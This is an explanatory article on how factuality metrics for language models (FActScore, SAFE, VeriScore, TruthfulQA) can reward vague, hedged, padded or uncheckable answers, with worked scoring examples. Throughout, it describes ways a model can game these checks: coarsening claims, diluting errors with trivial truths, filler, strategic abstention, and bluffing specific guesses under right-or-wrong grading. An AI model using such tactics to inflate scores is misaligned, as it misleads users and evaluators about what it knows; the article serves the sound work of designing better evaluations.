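# Vague and uncheckable claims as a way for language models to appear more accurate

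## What counts as a vague claim, and how is the accuracy of a long answer scored?

Language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, write fluent text that often contains false statements. To measure how often, researchers split an answer into separate statements, check each one against a source such as Wikipedia, and report the share that passes. A higher share can mean that the model knows more, or that it makes fewer statements that could fail. A checker can find little to mark wrong in generic, hedged or uncheckable remarks, so the score can rise while the reader learns less. Since 2023, researchers have used these scores to compare models and have trained models to raise them.

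Here are two invented biographies of the same musician.

> Yo-Yo Ma is an American cellist, born in Paris in 1951. He took up the cello at ten, studied at the Juilliard School, graduated from Harvard in 1976 and founded the Silk Road Project in 1998.

> Yo-Yo Ma is a well-known musician. He has performed in many countries, has worked with other musicians and has received recognition for his work.

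The specific biography gets Ma's birth year and the age he started the cello wrong. He was born in 1955 and started at four. Both errors are adapted from a sample answer that illustrates the method in *Fine-tuning Language Models for Factuality* (Tian, Mitchell and colleagues, 2023). If each piece of information counts as one claim, eight of the specific biography's ten claims are true, so it scores 80%. The generic biography makes five claims, all true, and scores 100%. The specific biography is worse for someone who needs Ma's birth year, but nearly everyone else learns more from it.

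### Six ways to avoid a detectable error

A model with no reliable information about a person's birth year could have written several things that don't require knowing it, instead of giving the wrong year.

| Way out | In place of "He was born in 1951" | What happens to the claim |
|---|---|---|
| Coarsening | "He was born in the 1950s." | A less specific claim, implied by the original, replaces it |
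| Hedging | "He was possibly born in 1951." | The claim stays; the commitment to it weakens |
| Uncheckable statement | "He was born to be a musician." | A claim that no evidence could settle replaces it |
| Obvious truth | "He is a human being." | A claim that holds for anyone replaces it |
| Filler claim | "Paris is the capital of France." | A true claim that does not help to answer the question replaces it |
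| Omission or abstention | Nothing, or "I don't know when he was born." | The claim disappears |

Hedging changes only the tone of a claim, while everything else in the table changes its content. If the person was born in another year, "possibly born in 1951" still gives the wrong year, and a checker that ignores "possibly" will mark it wrong.

Coarsening is the hardest of these to judge, because it keeps some of the information. It can also make a false claim true without giving the model any new information, as when "the 1950s" replaces an incorrect date of 1951. This can be sensible. *When Should LLMs Be Less Specific?* (2026), which proposes coarsening the uncertain parts of long answers, begins by observing that withholding a whole biography over one doubtful detail discards everything else in it. But *Answer Only as Precisely as Justified* (2026), which proposes a related method, warns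 that the same technique could make weak systems look trustworthy "through vagueness alone".

When a model adds obvious truths and filler to an answer instead of replacing other claims with them, the errors remain but make up a smaller share of the total. Adding ten claims like "Yo-Yo Ma breathes" would raise the specific biography's score from 8 out of 10 to 18 out of 20, or 90%. *CORE* (Jiang, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) gives the extreme case, a biography of Joe Biden that repeats "Biden is a human" ten times and gets a perfect score.

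Filler is not always obvious, and it may even be interesting. *Learning to Reason for Factuality* (Chen, Kulikov and colleagues, 2026) describes an early training run in which a model was asked who Leon Wildes was. The model identified him as an immigration attorney, said that details of his work were not readily available, and then gave a long, detailed and accurate account of immigration law that had almost nothing to do with Wildes.

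Philosophers use the word "vague" more narrowly than this. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Vagueness* defines a term as vague to the extent that it has borderline cases. "Tall" is vague because a man 1.8 metres tall is neither clearly tall nor clearly not tall, and measuring him more precisely wouldn't settle it. "Born in the 1950s" isn't vague in that sense, since it can be checked against a birth certificate. The entry also gives a second sense, "abnormal generality", which fits coarsening. In its example, a girl who isn't sure which channel carries the weather says it is "forty-something", which is more likely to be right than a specific number. The entry calls this hedging, but it counts as coarsening in the table because the content changes.

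The two senses often occur together. The Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science contrasts "Mary has 11 siblings", which a count will confirm or refute, with "Mary has many siblings", which can remain unclear even after the count. The phrase "many countries" in the generic biography is vague in both senses, because it doesn't specify which countries Ma has toured or how many would count as "many". The encyclopedia also gives a broadest sense, in which an answer is vague if it does not settle a question. This sense covers every row of the table and is the one that matters for scoring.

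### From a sentence to a score

Jiang and colleagues call the usual scoring procedure decompose-then-verify. Its best-known version is FActScore, which Min, Krishna and colleagues (2023) built around biographies in *FACTSCORE*. Most later work uses or adapts its metric. For example, one sentence they annotated, from a model's biography of the performer Ylona Garcia, says that she has appeared in various TV shows and names three: *ASAP*, *Wansapanataym Presents: Annika PINTAsera* and *Maalaala Mo Kaya*.

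The first step is to break the sentence into atomic claims, which are short statements that each contain one piece of information. In this case there are eight. A language model does the initial split, and in the human version of the procedure, annotators then correct it.

The annotators then check the claims against a source, in this case English Wikipedia. Four claims pass: that Garcia has appeared in various TV shows, that she has appeared in *ASAP*, that *ASAP* is a TV show, and that the letters stand for All-Star Sunday Afternoon Party. The two claims that she appeared in the other programmes fail. The annotators mark the last two claims, that each of those programmes is a TV show, as irrelevant because they only elaborate on the claims that failed.

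Factual precision is the number of supported claims divided by the number of all claims, which here is 4/8, or 50%. Min and colleagues do not state in their formula that the total includes irrelevant claims, but their published figures are consistent only if it does. For InstructGPT, an early OpenAI model, they report 42.3% supported, 43.2% unsupported and 14.0% irrelevant, with refusals making up the small remainder, and a score of 42.5%.

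The most generic claim in the Garcia sentence passed, but the claims about two of the three named programmes failed. If the model had stopped after "has appeared in various TV shows", the sentence would have scored 100%.

Measuring an answer's level of detail helps to catch this. Chen and colleagues measure it by the number of correct facts, S, rather than by length, since a model can also make an answer longer by inventing things. The specific biography of Ma has a detail level of 8 and the generic one has 5, so their order reverses.

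Detail level does not measure specificity, though, because a coarse claim and a precise one each count as one claim. If the specific biography said "the 1950s" instead of "1951", S would rise from 8 to 9 and precision from 80% to 90%. If it also said "the 1970s" instead of the correct "1976", neither number would change, but the reader would lose the year of Ma's degree.

Min and colleagues label a claim "unsupported" if Wikipedia contradicts it or has no evidence on it, so a true but little-known detail can lower a model's score as much as a false one. When they searched the wider web for 30 unsupported ChatGPT claims about obscure people, they found support for 3. *Beyond Precision* (2026) found that claims without supporting evidence were more common than contradicted ones for every model and dataset it tested. Contradictions were most common in biographies, where a wrong birth year may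 conflict with a stated one.

Vagueness makes a claim less likely to fail, but a vague claim can still fail. One model wrote that the actor Kang Ji-hwan had given money to various charities over the years, and the claim failed because his Wikipedia page doesn't mention any donations.

### FActScore, its caveat and its length penalty

FActScore is the average of S/T over the prompts a model answers, so refusals are excluded. Min and colleagues asked three commercial systems for biographies of 183 people and had human annotators check them. InstructGPT scored 42.5%, ChatGPT 58.3% and the search-based PerplexityAI 71.5%. Because the human check cost about $4 per biography, they also built an automatic version in which one language model splits the text into claims and another labels each claim true or false, using passages from the person's Wikipedia page. The best variants came within two percentage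 points of the human scores.

The automatic version has no "irrelevant" label, so how it scores filler depends on which sources it searches. A checker that searched only Leon Wildes's own page would find little support for filler about immigration law. Chen and colleagues used VeriScore, a later checker that searches the web, and it counted that filler as supported.

Two of the definition's stated assumptions directly affect how vague answers are scored. The first is that nobody could reasonably dispute whether the source supports a claim. Min and colleagues chose biographies partly for this reason, since they contain "specific (not vague) information". Even so, about a fifth of the disagreements between two annotators came from subjective wording, such as whether the actor Chadwick Boseman became a "pioneer". The second assumption is that every claim has equal weight, so "is a musician"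 counts as much as "graduated from Harvard in 1976". This simplification is tolerable for comparing models that all write ordinary, fact-filled biographies, but much less so when a model is pushed toward easy claims.

Min and colleagues acknowledge part of the problem. FActScore measures precision but not factual recall, the share of necessary facts that an answer includes. A model that often abstains or states fewer facts may therefore score higher, even though that behaviour is undesirable. Their example is a biography of Mary I of England that has high factual precision but never explains how she returned to the line of succession and became queen. They recommend reporting the score with the abstention rate and the average number of claims per answer.

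The results that Min (2023) published with the FActScore code show that the advice is good. Alpaca 7B and Vicuna 7B, two small open models from early 2023 built on the same base model, scored 39.7% and 38.9%. But Alpaca's biographies averaged 17 claims and Vicuna's 46, so Alpaca made roughly 7 supported claims per biography and Vicuna 18. The precision score alone puts the less informative model slightly ahead. However, the caveat concerns how many facts an answer contains, and counting claims would not reveal a model that wrote just as many claims but made each one less specific.

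The code also penalizes answers with few claims, which the paper's definition does not. If an answer yields fewer than ten claims, the program multiplies its score by exp(1 − 10/n), where n is the number of claims. The generic biography of Ma has five claims, so the factor is about 0.37 and its score drops from 100% to 37%. The specific biography has ten claims, so its score stays at 80%, and it now correctly ranks above the generic one.

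Five more remarks like "he has given many concerts" would lift the penalty and bring the generic biography back to 100%, because the n in the formula counts every extracted claim, whatever its content. The threshold of ten claims is about two sentences by Min's estimate, and Alpaca averages 17 claims. The penalty guards against one-line answers, and that was probably its only purpose. According to the documentation, it usually leaves the ranking of systems unchanged unless some of them consistently give very short answers.

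This flaw is more serious because researchers use the score to train models as well as to measure them. Tian and colleagues began doing so in 2023. They sampled several answers to each prompt, scored them with FActScore, and fine-tuned the model to prefer the higher-scoring answer in each pair. *FLAME* (Lin, Gao and colleagues, 2024) used the percentage of correct facts as a factuality reward, separate from its reward for following instructions. Chen and colleagues then cut the time needed to check one answer from about two minutes to under five seconds, and used claim-checking in online reinforcement learning, where a model is rewarded for answers it writes during training.

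## Which scoring rules reward less specific answers?

Suppose a user asks a language model when a minor composer was born. The model's best guess for the day is 12 May 1843, with a probability of 0.30. It gives 0.80 to the year 1843 and 0.99 to the nineteenth century. All three answers draw on the same knowledge. The scoring rule determines which one earns the most points, and two common rules lead to opposite choices.

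### Why the coarser claim is safer

Claim A implies claim B if B is true in every case where A is true. Anyone born on 12 May 1843 was born in 1843, so "1843" is right whenever the full date is right. It is also right if the composer's birthday fell on any of the other 364 days of that year. In symbols:

P(B) = P(A) + P(B and not A)

The last term cannot be negative, so B is at least as probable as A. In the example, the 0.80 probability for 1843 is the 0.30 for 12 May plus 0.50 for the rest of the year. The other 99 years of the century add 0.19.

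Under factual precision, an answer with a single claim scores either 100% or 0%, so its expected score is the probability that the claim passes: 30% for the day, 80% for the year and 99% for the century. "Before 1950" would score higher than the century, and "he was born" would score higher still because it cannot fail. *Guessing as Compression*, a paper on how people guess, gives a similar example from football, where "Some country will win the world cup" would be a great guess if probability were all that mattered.

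These figures assume that the model's probabilities are accurate, so that about 30% of the dates it rates at 0.30 are right, but the incentive doesn't depend on that assumption. However badly a model judges its own confidence, replacing every birth date in a batch with its century makes some false answers true without making any true answer false. A model can therefore gain by making all its claims less specific, even if it can't tell which ones are likely to be wrong.

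The way a program splits the answer into claims makes a small difference. If it splits "born on 12 May 1843" into one claim about the date and one about the year, the expected precision is the average of 30% and 80%, or 55%. This reduces the penalty for being specific, but an average can't exceed the largest number in it, so giving only the century still scores higher.

### Dilution

A model can also raise its score by adding trivially true claims, as in the padded biography of Yo-Yo Ma. An answer with five correct claims out of ten scores 50%, and adding ten trivially true ones raises the score to 75%.

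More generally, an extra claim raises an answer's expected precision only if it is more likely to pass than the answer's average claim. Suppose a biography of the composer has ten claims with an average probability of 0.90. Adding his birth year, at 0.80, lowers the expected score from 90% to about 89%. In a poor biography, with an average of 0.50, adding the same year raises the expected score from 50% to about 53%. The incentive to leave out a year that is probably right therefore grows with the accuracy of the rest of the biography.

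A model doesn't need a supply of obvious facts to pad its answer. Jiang and colleagues point out that it can instead paraphrase whatever it is most sure of. For example, it could state the composer's century in five different ways. Experiments have since measured how much such padding can raise a score.

### Truth and information as separate goals

Dorst and Mandelkern (2021) argue in *Good Guesses* that when people guess, they trade accuracy against informativity, meaning how specific the guess is. In a summary of the paper, Dorst (2022) credits the philosopher William James with pointing out in 1897 that the two goals compete.

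The philosopher of science Karl Popper made the conflict between informativeness and probability central to his account of scientific progress. In his example, "It will rain on Friday and it will be fine on Saturday" tells us more than either half alone, but is less likely, or at best equally likely, to be true. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Karl Popper*, he held that a theory's informative content varies inversely with its probability. He therefore rejected the view that, other things being equal, scientists should prefer the more probable theory. A theory with more content rules out more, so it is easier to test and has greater predictive power.

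The composer's dates show that the more days an answer rules out, the more ways it can be wrong. The nineteenth century had 36,524 days. "12 May 1843" rules out all but one of them, "1843" rules out all but 365, and "the nineteenth century" rules out none.

Popper wanted theories that had high content and were also close to the truth, so he didn't value improbability for its own sake. He tried to define closeness by comparing a theory's true consequences with its false ones. In 1974 David Miller and Pavel Tichý, working independently, showed that his definitions can't rank one false theory as closer to the truth than another. If one false theory has more content than another, it has more true consequences but also more false ones. For example, if the composer was born in 1842, "1843" and "12 May 1843" are both wrong, and Popper's comparison can't rank them. A scoring rule that gives credit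 for near misses therefore needs a separate definition of closeness.

The inverse relation holds for Popper's logical probability, which measures how little a statement rules out, but a model's confidence also depends on what it has learned. A model that had learned from the composer's birth certificate might give 0.98 to the exact day, so its answer could be both specific and almost certainly right. Specificity and accuracy conflict when the model's knowledge is fixed and it can choose only how much of it to assert. A high precision score therefore doesn't prove that a model's answers are vague.

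The American philosopher Isaac Levi built this distinction into a formula. *The value of truth and the value of information* (2006) traces his theory from his 1967 book *Gambling with Truth* and treats truth and information as its two basic cognitive values. Olsson (2006), in *Potential Answers*, sets out the calculation. An inquirer should accept the claim A with the highest expected epistemic utility, a weighted average of the probability that A is true and the information in A. After rescaling, this becomes:

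Q(A) − q × M(A)

Q(A) is the inquirer's actual probability for A. M(A) is a separate measure of how much A leaves open, so a vague claim has a high M and loses more. q is the inquirer's boldness, or how much they value information relative to truth.

Olsson's example is a liquid that will turn red, white or blue in a chemical reaction. The inquirer gives red a probability of 0.90, white 0.09 and blue 0.01. Before any evidence, the three colours count as equally informative, so each has an M of 1/3.

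| Claim | Q | M | Utility at q = 0.3 | Utility at q = 0.2 | Utility at q = 0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Red | 0.90 | 1/3 | **0.80** | 0.83 | 0.90 |
| Red or white | 0.99 | 2/3 | 0.79 | **0.86** | 0.99 |
| Red, white or blue | 1.00 | 1 | 0.70 | 0.80 | **1.00** |

The more cautious inquirer answers "red or white" and the bolder one answers "red", with the switch at q = 0.27. Only q, the weight on information, changes between the columns; the liquid is the same. At q = 0 the inquirer never goes beyond what was already certain, and Levi calls such a person an inductive sceptic. A precision-only score also gives information zero weight, though it may look like a neutral measure of truth.

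Levi also limited q to at most 1, so that an inquirer never has reason to prefer a contradiction. A contradiction, such as "the colour is both red and white", rules out everything and so counts as maximally informative. Its utility is 0, while that of the uninformative "red, white or blue" is 1 − q, which is not negative when q is at most 1.

The theory doesn't require a particular q below that limit. Dorst makes a similar point about a student choosing a law school. One person may guess "Yale" and another "Yale, Harvard, or Stanford", and neither is making a mistake. But people do find some guesses odd, and a rule based only on probability wouldn't account for this. "Yale or Harvard" sounds natural and "Yale, Stanford, or NYU" doesn't, although in his example the second is slightly more probable, at 70% against 68%. *Guessing as Compression* gives a similar example, in which someone sees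 a small bird and says it might be a sparrow or an ostrich. Adding "or an ostrich" can't make the guess less probable, yet it seems absurd. The paper traces the argument partly to Yaniv and Foster (1995).

Levi treats "red or white" as a potential answer to the question of what colour the liquid will be. Olsson's objection, which matters for grading, is that someone who asked that question would not be satisfied and would keep looking. He thinks "red or white" fully answers a more modest question, about the strongest conclusion the evidence allows, but only partly answers the original one. He does not count "red, white or blue" as even a partial answer. Levi defends his view by arguing that doubt comes in degrees, so anyone who wants to exclude partial suspension of judgement must justify doing so.

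The same dispute arises when someone asks for a birthday and the model answers "1843". A grader has to decide whether the year is right, wrong or partly right, and many tests accept only the complete answer.

### Tests that reward the specific guess

An exact-match test gives one point for an answer that matches the accepted one and zero for anything else. If the composer question asks for the full date, the expected scores are 0.30 for the day and zero for the year, the century and "I don't know". The best answer is now 12 May 1843, even though it is probably wrong. Even a model with no idea of the birthday would do better to name a day at random, since it would have a 1 in 365 chance of earning the point.

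Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025), in *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, use this incentive to explain why models keep inventing facts after training meant to stop them. They prove that if a grader scores every response one or zero, and abstentions always get zero, then abstaining is never the best response, whatever probabilities the model assigns to the possible answers. They compare the models to students who bluff in exams, and note that bluffs tend to be specific, such as "September 30" rather than "Sometime in autumn". They also asked the open-weight model DeepSeek-V3 for Kalai's birthday, and told it to answer only if it knew. In three attempts it gave three different wrong dates, none of them in autumn, when his birthday falls.

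Kalai and colleagues examined ten widely used benchmarks, including tests of science, mathematics and programming. Nine graded answers as right or wrong and gave no credit for "I don't know". The tenth, WildBench, has a language model grade answers on a ten-point scale, but an admission of ignorance might still score below a fair answer containing invented facts. They conclude that adding a few tests for hallucination won't be enough. On most of the tests that developers care about, a model that always guesses will outscore an otherwise identical model that admits uncertainty.

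Precision counts errors but ignores omissions, so an answer that gives only the century loses nothing for leaving out the year. Exact match does penalize the missing year, but it scores a wrong date the same as a blank. It also gives no credit for "1843", even though the model had good grounds for that answer.

In *Teaching Language Models to Adapt Answer Granularity to Their Confidence*, Ellinger and Groh (2026) give the example of a model asked for Albert Einstein's birthday, whose sampled answers all give 1879 but disagree about the day and month. Guessing a full date would overstate what the model knows, and abstaining would leave out the year. Their measure of accuracy counts a correct year as right even when the reference answer is a full date, and they warn that accuracy alone can favour coarse answers. Accuracy measured by exact matching favours the full date instead, so a higher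 figure is hard to interpret without knowing which measure a paper uses. Ellinger and Groh propose a score that weighs information against error, which would make the year the best answer in this example.

Right-or-wrong grading does not always favour specific answers. Kalai and colleagues mostly discuss questions with a single factual answer. For open-ended requests such as biographies, they suggest that their framework could count any response with at least one falsehood as an error, although it would be natural to consider how many errors there are. Under that strict version, a biography with ten independent claims, each 95% likely to be true, has only about a 60% chance of being marked correct. Diluting errors with extra true claims no longer helps, because a single error still fails the whole biography. But removing claims or making them less specific helps a great deal, and a biography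 made entirely of safe generalities would pass. Right-or-wrong grading pushed the model toward the exact birthday only because the grader accepted nothing less specific.

### Penalties for wrong answers and credit for abstaining

Kalai and colleagues propose telling the model how confident it should be before it answers. With a threshold t, a correct answer earns 1 point, "I don't know" earns 0, and a mistake costs t/(1 − t) points. If the model's answer has probability p, its expected score is:

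p − (1 − p) × t/(1 − t)

This is above zero exactly when p is greater than t. The penalty is 1 at a threshold of 0.5 and 9 at a threshold of 0.9. (For 0.75, the paper gives a penalty of 2, but its formula gives 3.) Some standardised exams have used similar penalties. Kalai and colleagues want the instructions to state the threshold. Otherwise no model is best in general, because more cautious models do better as the hidden penalty increases.

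The same idea appears in epistemic utility theory, which applies decision theory to beliefs. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Epistemic Utility Arguments for Epistemic Norms* describes a simple version in which believing a truth has positive value and believing a falsehood has negative value. If these values are R and −W, believing a claim has a higher expected value than suspending judgement when the claim's probability exceeds W/(R + W). The proposal for benchmarks is the case where R is 1 and W is t/(1 − t).

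In this simple version, though, all true answers earn the same score, however specific they are. The penalty can discourage a model from guessing when it is unsure, but it doesn't encourage more specific answers. Here are the expected scores for the composer example with a penalty of 1, alongside those under the two earlier rules.

| Scoring rule | Day | Year | Century | "I don't know" | Best answer |
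|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Precision only | 0.30 | 0.80 | 0.99 | Not scored | Century |
| Exact match, no penalty | 0.30 | 0 | 0 | 0 | Day |
| Exact match, anything else costs 1 | −0.40 | −1 | −1 | 0 | "I don't know" |
| Any true answer counts, errors cost 1 | −0.40 | 0.60 | 0.98 | 0 | Century |

The year is not the best answer under any of these rules. If the grader accepts only the full date, the penalty makes "I don't know" a better answer than a bad guess. If the grader also accepts coarser answers, the century is the best answer with or without the penalty. Kalai and colleagues acknowledge that "correct", "incorrect" and "I don't know" are incomplete categories, and that omitting details is another way to signal uncertainty.

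Developers can get a similar effect by rewarding abstention instead of penalizing mistakes. If a correct answer scores 1, a wrong one 0 and "I don't know" r, a model should answer only when its probability of being right is above r. *Rewarding Intellectual Humility Learning When Not To Answer In Large Language Models* (2026) tested a reward for abstaining in reinforcement learning. The size of the reward controlled the trade-off between accuracy and fewer wrong answers. Moderate rewards reduced wrong answers without severely harming performance, especially in larger models.

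*Train for Truth, Keep the Skills* (2025) gave an explicit expression of uncertainty the same reward as a correct answer. Under such a rule "I don't know" always earns full marks, so the reward alone gives a model no reason to answer anything. The trained model, Qwen3-8B, still answered some questions, presumably because of other parts of the training. On PopQA, a set of short factual questions, it abstained on 55.2% of the questions, and its accuracy on those it attempted rose from 22.3% to 40.2%. That is about 18 right and 27 wrong answers per hundred questions, whereas the original model rarely abstained and got most of them wrong. The model did become more reliable, but its accuracy on attempted questions makes it look as if it had learned more facts, when it actually gave slightly fewer correct answers.

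### TruthfulQA's two scores

Lin, Hilton and Evans (2021) partly addressed this problem in *TruthfulQA*, an early benchmark that scores truthfulness and informativeness separately. Its 817 questions, such as what happens if you smash a mirror, invite popular misconceptions. An answer counts as truthful if it avoids asserting anything false. They point out that a model could therefore be perfectly truthful by replying "No comment" to every question, so they also score whether an answer is informative, that is, whether it reduces the uncertainty raised by the question. They loosely compare the two scores to precision and recall.

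Human evaluators chose from a list of labels, each with a fixed score between 0 and 1. "You smash a mirror", as an answer to the mirror question, gets 1.0 for truth and 0.0 for information. "Voodoo dolls have many uses" is labeled "vague" and gets 0.2 for information. "I have no comment" gets 1.0 for truth. It gets 0.1 for information if someone could have answered the question, and 1.0 if nobody could, as with a question in 2021 about who won the 2032 presidential election. For the main results, an answer counted as true if its truth score was at least 0.5, and as informative if its information score was at least 0.5.

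The results look different under the second score. Lin and colleagues tested GPT-3, then OpenAI's main language model, with an ordinary prompt and with a "helpful" prompt containing instructions to avoid common myths and to say "I have no comment" unless completely certain. The table also includes a much smaller GPT-3 model and the smallest version of UnifiedQA, a model trained for question answering.

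| Model | True | Informative | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3, 175 billion parameters, ordinary prompt | 20.4% | 97.6% | 18.2% |
| GPT-3, 175 billion parameters, "helpful" prompt | 58.1% | 63.3% | 21.4% |
| GPT-3, 350 million parameters, ordinary prompt | 37.0% | 72.7% | 14.2% |
| UnifiedQA, 60 million parameters | 58.0% | 49.2% | 8.0% |

The helpful prompt nearly tripled the share of true answers, but the share that were both true and informative rose by only about three percentage points. Almost all of the gain came from answers that were true but uninformative. The tiny UnifiedQA model ties with the best result in the study on truth alone, but falls well behind when answers must also be informative. A human participant with internet access gave true answers to 94% of the questions and answers that were both true and informative to 87%.

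The study's best-known finding is that larger models were generally less truthful. The small GPT-3 model gave true answers 37.0% of the time, compared with 20.4% for the large one, but when answers also had to be informative, the large model led by 18.2% to 14.2%. Lin and colleagues note that the larger models were more informative. The large model did assert many more falsehoods, so the finding stands, but the small model's advantage came from true answers that gave little information.

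These two scores detect silence, tautologies and empty generalities, but they are much less sensitive to answers that are merely less specific. When the question is where Walt Disney's body is, the accepted true answers range from the cemetery, Forest Lawn Memorial Park, to "interred in the U.S." The label for a partial answer is worth 0.7 for information, well above the cut-off. If evaluators gave that label to "the nineteenth century" in the composer example, that answer would count as both true and informative 99% of the time, and the year would again score lower, at 80%.

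## How do automatic fact-checkers treat hedged and uncheckable sentences?

The calculations so far assumed that every claim is true or false and that a checker can tell which. Much of what language models write doesn't fit that assumption. Here are four sentences about an invented chemist, Anna Koval:

- "She was born in Kyiv."
- "She may have been born in Kyiv."
- "She is widely seen as influential."
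- "She worked in several fields."

A birth record would settle the precise claim about Kyiv. The hedged version makes the same claim with less commitment. The evaluative claim doesn't specify whose opinion counts, or how many people must share it to justify "widely". The general statement about her fields is probably true of most chemists with a long career. An automatic checker has to handle each of these sentences, and designers have chosen different ways to do it.

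### Dropped, unsupported or supported

A checker can drop an uncheckable sentence before scoring, count it as unsupported, or count it as supported. Suppose the rest of Koval's biography contains nine claims, six of them supported, and the model has one more sentence to write.

| Tenth sentence | Supported / total | Precision |
|---|---|---|
| Precise claim that passes | 7/10 | 70% |
| Precise claim that fails | 6/10 | 60% |
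| Uncheckable sentence, dropped | 6/9 | 66.7% |
| Uncheckable sentence, counted as unsupported | 6/10 | 60% |
| Uncheckable sentence, counted as supported | 7/10 | 70% |

If six of a response's nine other claims pass, adding a precise claim with probability p of passing gives an expected precision of (6 + p)/10. If the checker drops uncheckable sentences, the model scores higher by writing one instead whenever p is below 2/3. If the checker counts them as supported, an uncheckable sentence scores higher than any precise claim that isn't certain to pass. Counting them as unsupported removes the reward for evasion, but it also treats every opinion or piece of advice as an error, even when the user asked for one.

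If a fact-checker drops every sentence in an answer as uncheckable, it has no claims left from which to calculate precision. Amatya, Setty and colleagues (2026), in *Do Factuality Methods Make LLMs More Factual?*, gave such answers a precision of zero. This choice makes a large difference for models that give very short answers. One model in their comparison usually replied to general questions with a single word, and its precision was 10.1% when answers with no checkable claims were included and 78.1% when they were excluded.

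### SAFE checks nearly everything

Wei and colleagues (2024) built SAFE, the Search-Augmented Factuality Evaluator, to check claims in more than biographies. *VERISCORE* (Song, Kim and Iyyer, 2024) describes and criticizes its steps. SAFE first splits each sentence into claims, using the FActScore prompt with a short task description added. A language model then rewrites each claim so that it makes sense on its own, turning "She worked in several fields" into "Anna Koval worked in several fields". The claim must include the name because SAFE searches Google for evidence. FActScore could leave the pronoun because it checked each claim against the Wikipedia article of the person described.

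Next, the model decides whether each claim is relevant enough to check. This step is meant to exclude stray remarks, such as "The Nile River is in Egypt" in an answer about the Eiffel Tower. For each remaining claim, the model writes a series of search queries, refining them as results come in, and then judges whether the results support the claim.

No step checks whether evidence could ever settle a claim, so all four Koval sentences can reach the search stage. When Song and colleagues ran the extraction and rewriting steps on varied texts, the resulting claims included "I am 1000% better", "My grandpa assembled a TV" and "All My Sons has key themes". The relevance check might have removed some of these, but it worked poorly on five other texts. It removed 11% of 211 claims, and 58% of the removed claims were relevant. The other removed claims were tautologies or not claims at all.

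A generality that reaches the search stage has a good chance of passing, since any page that lists Koval's fields will support "several fields". An evaluation is less predictable, since it may pass if a page calls her influential but fail if the pages only describe her work.

### VeriScore checks only what it considers verifiable

Song and colleagues designed VeriScore because they thought this approach was unfair outside biographies. Answers to open-ended questions mix facts with analogies, examples and hypotheticals. One answer in their paper compares betacyanin, a plant pigment, to a superhero cape, and a checker that looks for evidence of this comparison will penalize the model for a figure of speech. They also found claims that can't be split without losing their meaning, such as the claim that Andrew Johnson's impeachment set a precedent for later ones.

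VeriScore therefore extracts only verifiable claims. Each describes a single event or state, with the details of time and place needed to identify it. The extraction prompt excludes stories, personal experiences, hypotheticals, opinions, suggestions, advice and instructions. A model reads one sentence at a time, along with up to three sentences before it and one after, and either lists the claims or writes "No verifiable claim." This context lets it replace "she" with a name in the same step. VeriScore then uses each claim as a Google query, and a model decides whether up to ten search results support it.

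Three annotators compared the claim lists from the two methods on 120 texts. They preferred VeriScore's list in 334 of 360 judgments, including most of those on biographies.

The amount of text that VeriScore skips depends heavily on the type of writing. Song and colleagues counted the verifiable claims per sentence in answers written by GPT-4, then one of OpenAI's strongest models:

| Type of answer | Verifiable claims per sentence |
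|---|---|
| Creative stories | 0.03 |
| Everyday ChatGPT requests | 0.92 |
| Simple explanations for lay readers | 1.71 |
| Answers to history questions | 1.90 |
| Biographies | 2.08 |
| Continuations of non-fiction books | 2.31 |

They also used GPT-4's output to train a cheaper extractor. The answer was "No verifiable claim" in 31,819 of the 99,592 training examples, even after the researchers had discarded half of such cases at random. Before that, the share must have been about 48%. The training data included stories and personal anecdotes, so this figure overstates the share for ordinary factual answers.

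Metropolitansky and Larson (2025), in *Towards Effective Extraction and Evaluation of Factual Claims*, independently compared SAFE and VeriScore with human annotators on 396 answers from Microsoft Copilot, a chatbot that searches the web. The annotators found a factual claim in 63% of sentences. SAFE extracted claims from 98.7% of sentences and VeriScore from 40.4%. SAFE therefore checks many sentences that people consider uncheckable, while VeriScore misses about a third of the sentences they consider factual. Some of the sentences VeriScore misses will contain precise claims, true or false, that should have counted in the model's score.

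Leaving uncheckable text out of the score is fair when the user wanted that text. If someone asks how to prepare for a job interview and the answer contains eight tips and two correct facts, a method that treats the tips as failed claims gives it 20%, while VeriScore gives it 100%. But suppose Koval's biography has ten precise claims, four of them wrong, and the model replaces those four with remarks about her influence and creativity. The biography's precision rises from 60% to 100%, as it would if the model had deleted the errors. VeriScore's extractor cannot distinguish an opinion that answers the question from one that fills a gap in the model's knowledge. However, VeriScore's final score combines precision with a measure of how many supported claims the answer contains, which the replacements don't raise.

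Researchers still use VeriScore's design. *VeriFastScore* (2025) speeds up the process but keeps the same definition of a verifiable claim, and *Only Say What You Know* (2026) uses VeriScore, run with OpenAI's GPT-5, as its main measure.

### Generalities fall on both sides of the line

It is often unclear whether a sentence like "She worked in several fields" describes something verifiable. Metropolitansky and Larson built a claim extractor, Claimify, which first removes unverifiable content. It dropped a sentence saying that many archaeological discoveries this century had changed our understanding of history, because it classed the sentence as too broad. But it kept and classed as specific the claim that Islamic calligraphy "developed various styles and scripts over time and across regions", which seems just as broad.

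When an extractor keeps a general claim, a more specific fact in the search results can support it. Song and colleagues give the example of a claim that Indigenous women in Australia were not fully enfranchised "until much later". It passed because a search result gave the year, 1962. The model got full credit, the same as if it had given the year itself. In the biographies that Amatya and colleagues scored, VeriScore likewise accepted the claim that the singer Mindy Smith had performed at festivals and venues across the United States.

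A claim can also be too vague to pass. Annotators could not verify "Martha had passed away" because nothing in the claim identified Martha. Leaving out details of what happened makes a claim safer, but the checker can have nothing to search for if the claim doesn't identify the person involved.

Even emptier sentences can raise the scores from checkers that rate a whole text at once. Ramprasad and Wallace (2024), in *Do Automatic Factuality Metrics Measure Factuality?*, tested six measures of whether a summary agrees with its source document. Adding stock phrases with no real content raised the scores from most of them. For several measures, the increase was often larger than the gain from switching to a model that wrote more accurate summaries. The exception was directly asking GPT-4o-mini, a small OpenAI model, to rate the summary's consistency, where the padding barely changed the scores.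 However, this method became worse at telling supported summaries from unsupported ones when the source document contradicted what the model had learned in training.

### What happens to "may"

How a fact-checker scores "She may have been born in Kyiv" depends on how its extractor handles the hedge. If the extractor removes "may", the verifier checks the claim "She was born in Kyiv", and the hedge has no effect on the score. If the extractor treats the sentence as speculation, it drops the claim, and the model has mentioned Kyiv without any risk of being marked wrong. If the extractor keeps "may", the verifier needs a rule for what counts as support for a possibility.

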